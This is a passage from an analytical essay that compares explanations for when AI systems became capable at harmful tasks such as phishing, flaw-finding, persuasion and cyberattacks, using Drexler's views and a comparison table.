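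But Drexler also expected broad ability to come mainly from such combinations. He thought it "implausible" that training a single system by trial and error was the best way to get both witty conversation and skilful driving, since AI then had trouble transferring what it learned even between similar games. OpenAI presented GPT-2 the following month. Its successors learned to translate, argue and write code from the same basic training. A single model became competitive with experienced debaters, whereas Project Debater, which was carefully divided into separate parts, had fallen short of human experts.

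Drexler's doubt was about reinforcement learning, and LLMs got most of their breadth from predicting text, so they do not strictly refute it. His account still describes how people often use LLMs. The systems in DARPA's 2025 contest combined LLMs with conventional testing tools, and the attackers that Google reported in November 2026 used several models together. The account explains less well where the models' abilities came from. *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), by someone who had discussed the account with Drexler several times, called its ideas important but expressed scepticism about many of its conclusions.

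A rough comparison of the cases shows how far each explanation goes.

| Task | Is failure cheap? | Is the result soon clear? | Is all the work on a computer? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opening fake accounts | Yes | Yes | Yes | A narrow program read distorted text almost perfectly by 2014 |
| Targeted phishing | Yes | Yes | Yes | LLMs matched experts in a small 2024 study |
| Finding software flaws | Yes | Yes | Yes | One model found thousands in 2026 |
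| Political persuasion | No | No | Yes | LLMs beat experts in 2026 |
| A whole cyberattack | No | Usually | Yes | Google reported the first fully automated one in 2026 |
| Laboratory work by beginners | No | No | No | LLMs gave no clear benefit in 2025 |

Weak or narrow systems made early progress on tasks where a failed attempt had little consequence and results came quickly, such as reading CAPTCHAs, sending phishing messages on Twitter and finding the easier software flaws. Success at persuasion and whole cyberattacks came later and from much broader models. Those two features do not account for it, and general training on text and code is a better explanation.

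Only the column about computer work matches every outcome. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because the table has only one failure and any feature specific to laboratory work would match equally well. The randomised study of biology tasks done on a computer is better evidence, because LLMs clearly helped beginners with those tasks.

### Do harmless tasks show the same pattern?

Harmless tasks have surprised people in much the same ways. Chess needed far less general intelligence than Hofstadter expected. Computers became much better at recognising objects around 2012, and according to *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, most of the scientific ideas behind the improvement dated from the 1980s. AI has since solved important open problems in mathematics, a field where software can check proofs.

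Long, harmless jobs have also been difficult for AI. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) cited findings that AI still failed at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Models have improved since then, but the figure shows that a system can be good at many parts of a job and still rarely complete it, even when the work is done on a computer.

The same essay on Moravec's paradox gives a reason to be wary of any simple rule about which tasks are easy for AI. The paradox is the popular idea that tasks that are hard for people are easy for AI, and the reverse. The essay argues that nobody has tested this idea, and that it seems true because researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both, such as noughts and crosses, or hard for both, such as predicting share prices. Discussions of harm probably have a similar gap. Nobody argues about whether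 a program can send a million identical emails, so the recorded claims are mostly about tasks whose difficulty was open to dispute.

Some harmful tasks have an unusually low standard of success. A swindler who failed with 95% of targets could still become rich, while a freelancer who failed 95% of customers would soon have no work. Advertisers work with odds similar to the swindler's, which suggests that tolerance for failure makes these tasks easier for AI, not the harm itself. A misuse of biology that needs every step to work is more like the freelancer's job.

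Many harmful tasks also involve an opponent who can change the task. Websites replaced their puzzles after programs learned to solve them, and software companies patch the flaws that attackers use. Few harmless tasks change this way, and even in chess, neither opponent can change the rules. An AI's measured success rate at a harmful task can therefore fall quickly even when the AI is as capable as before.
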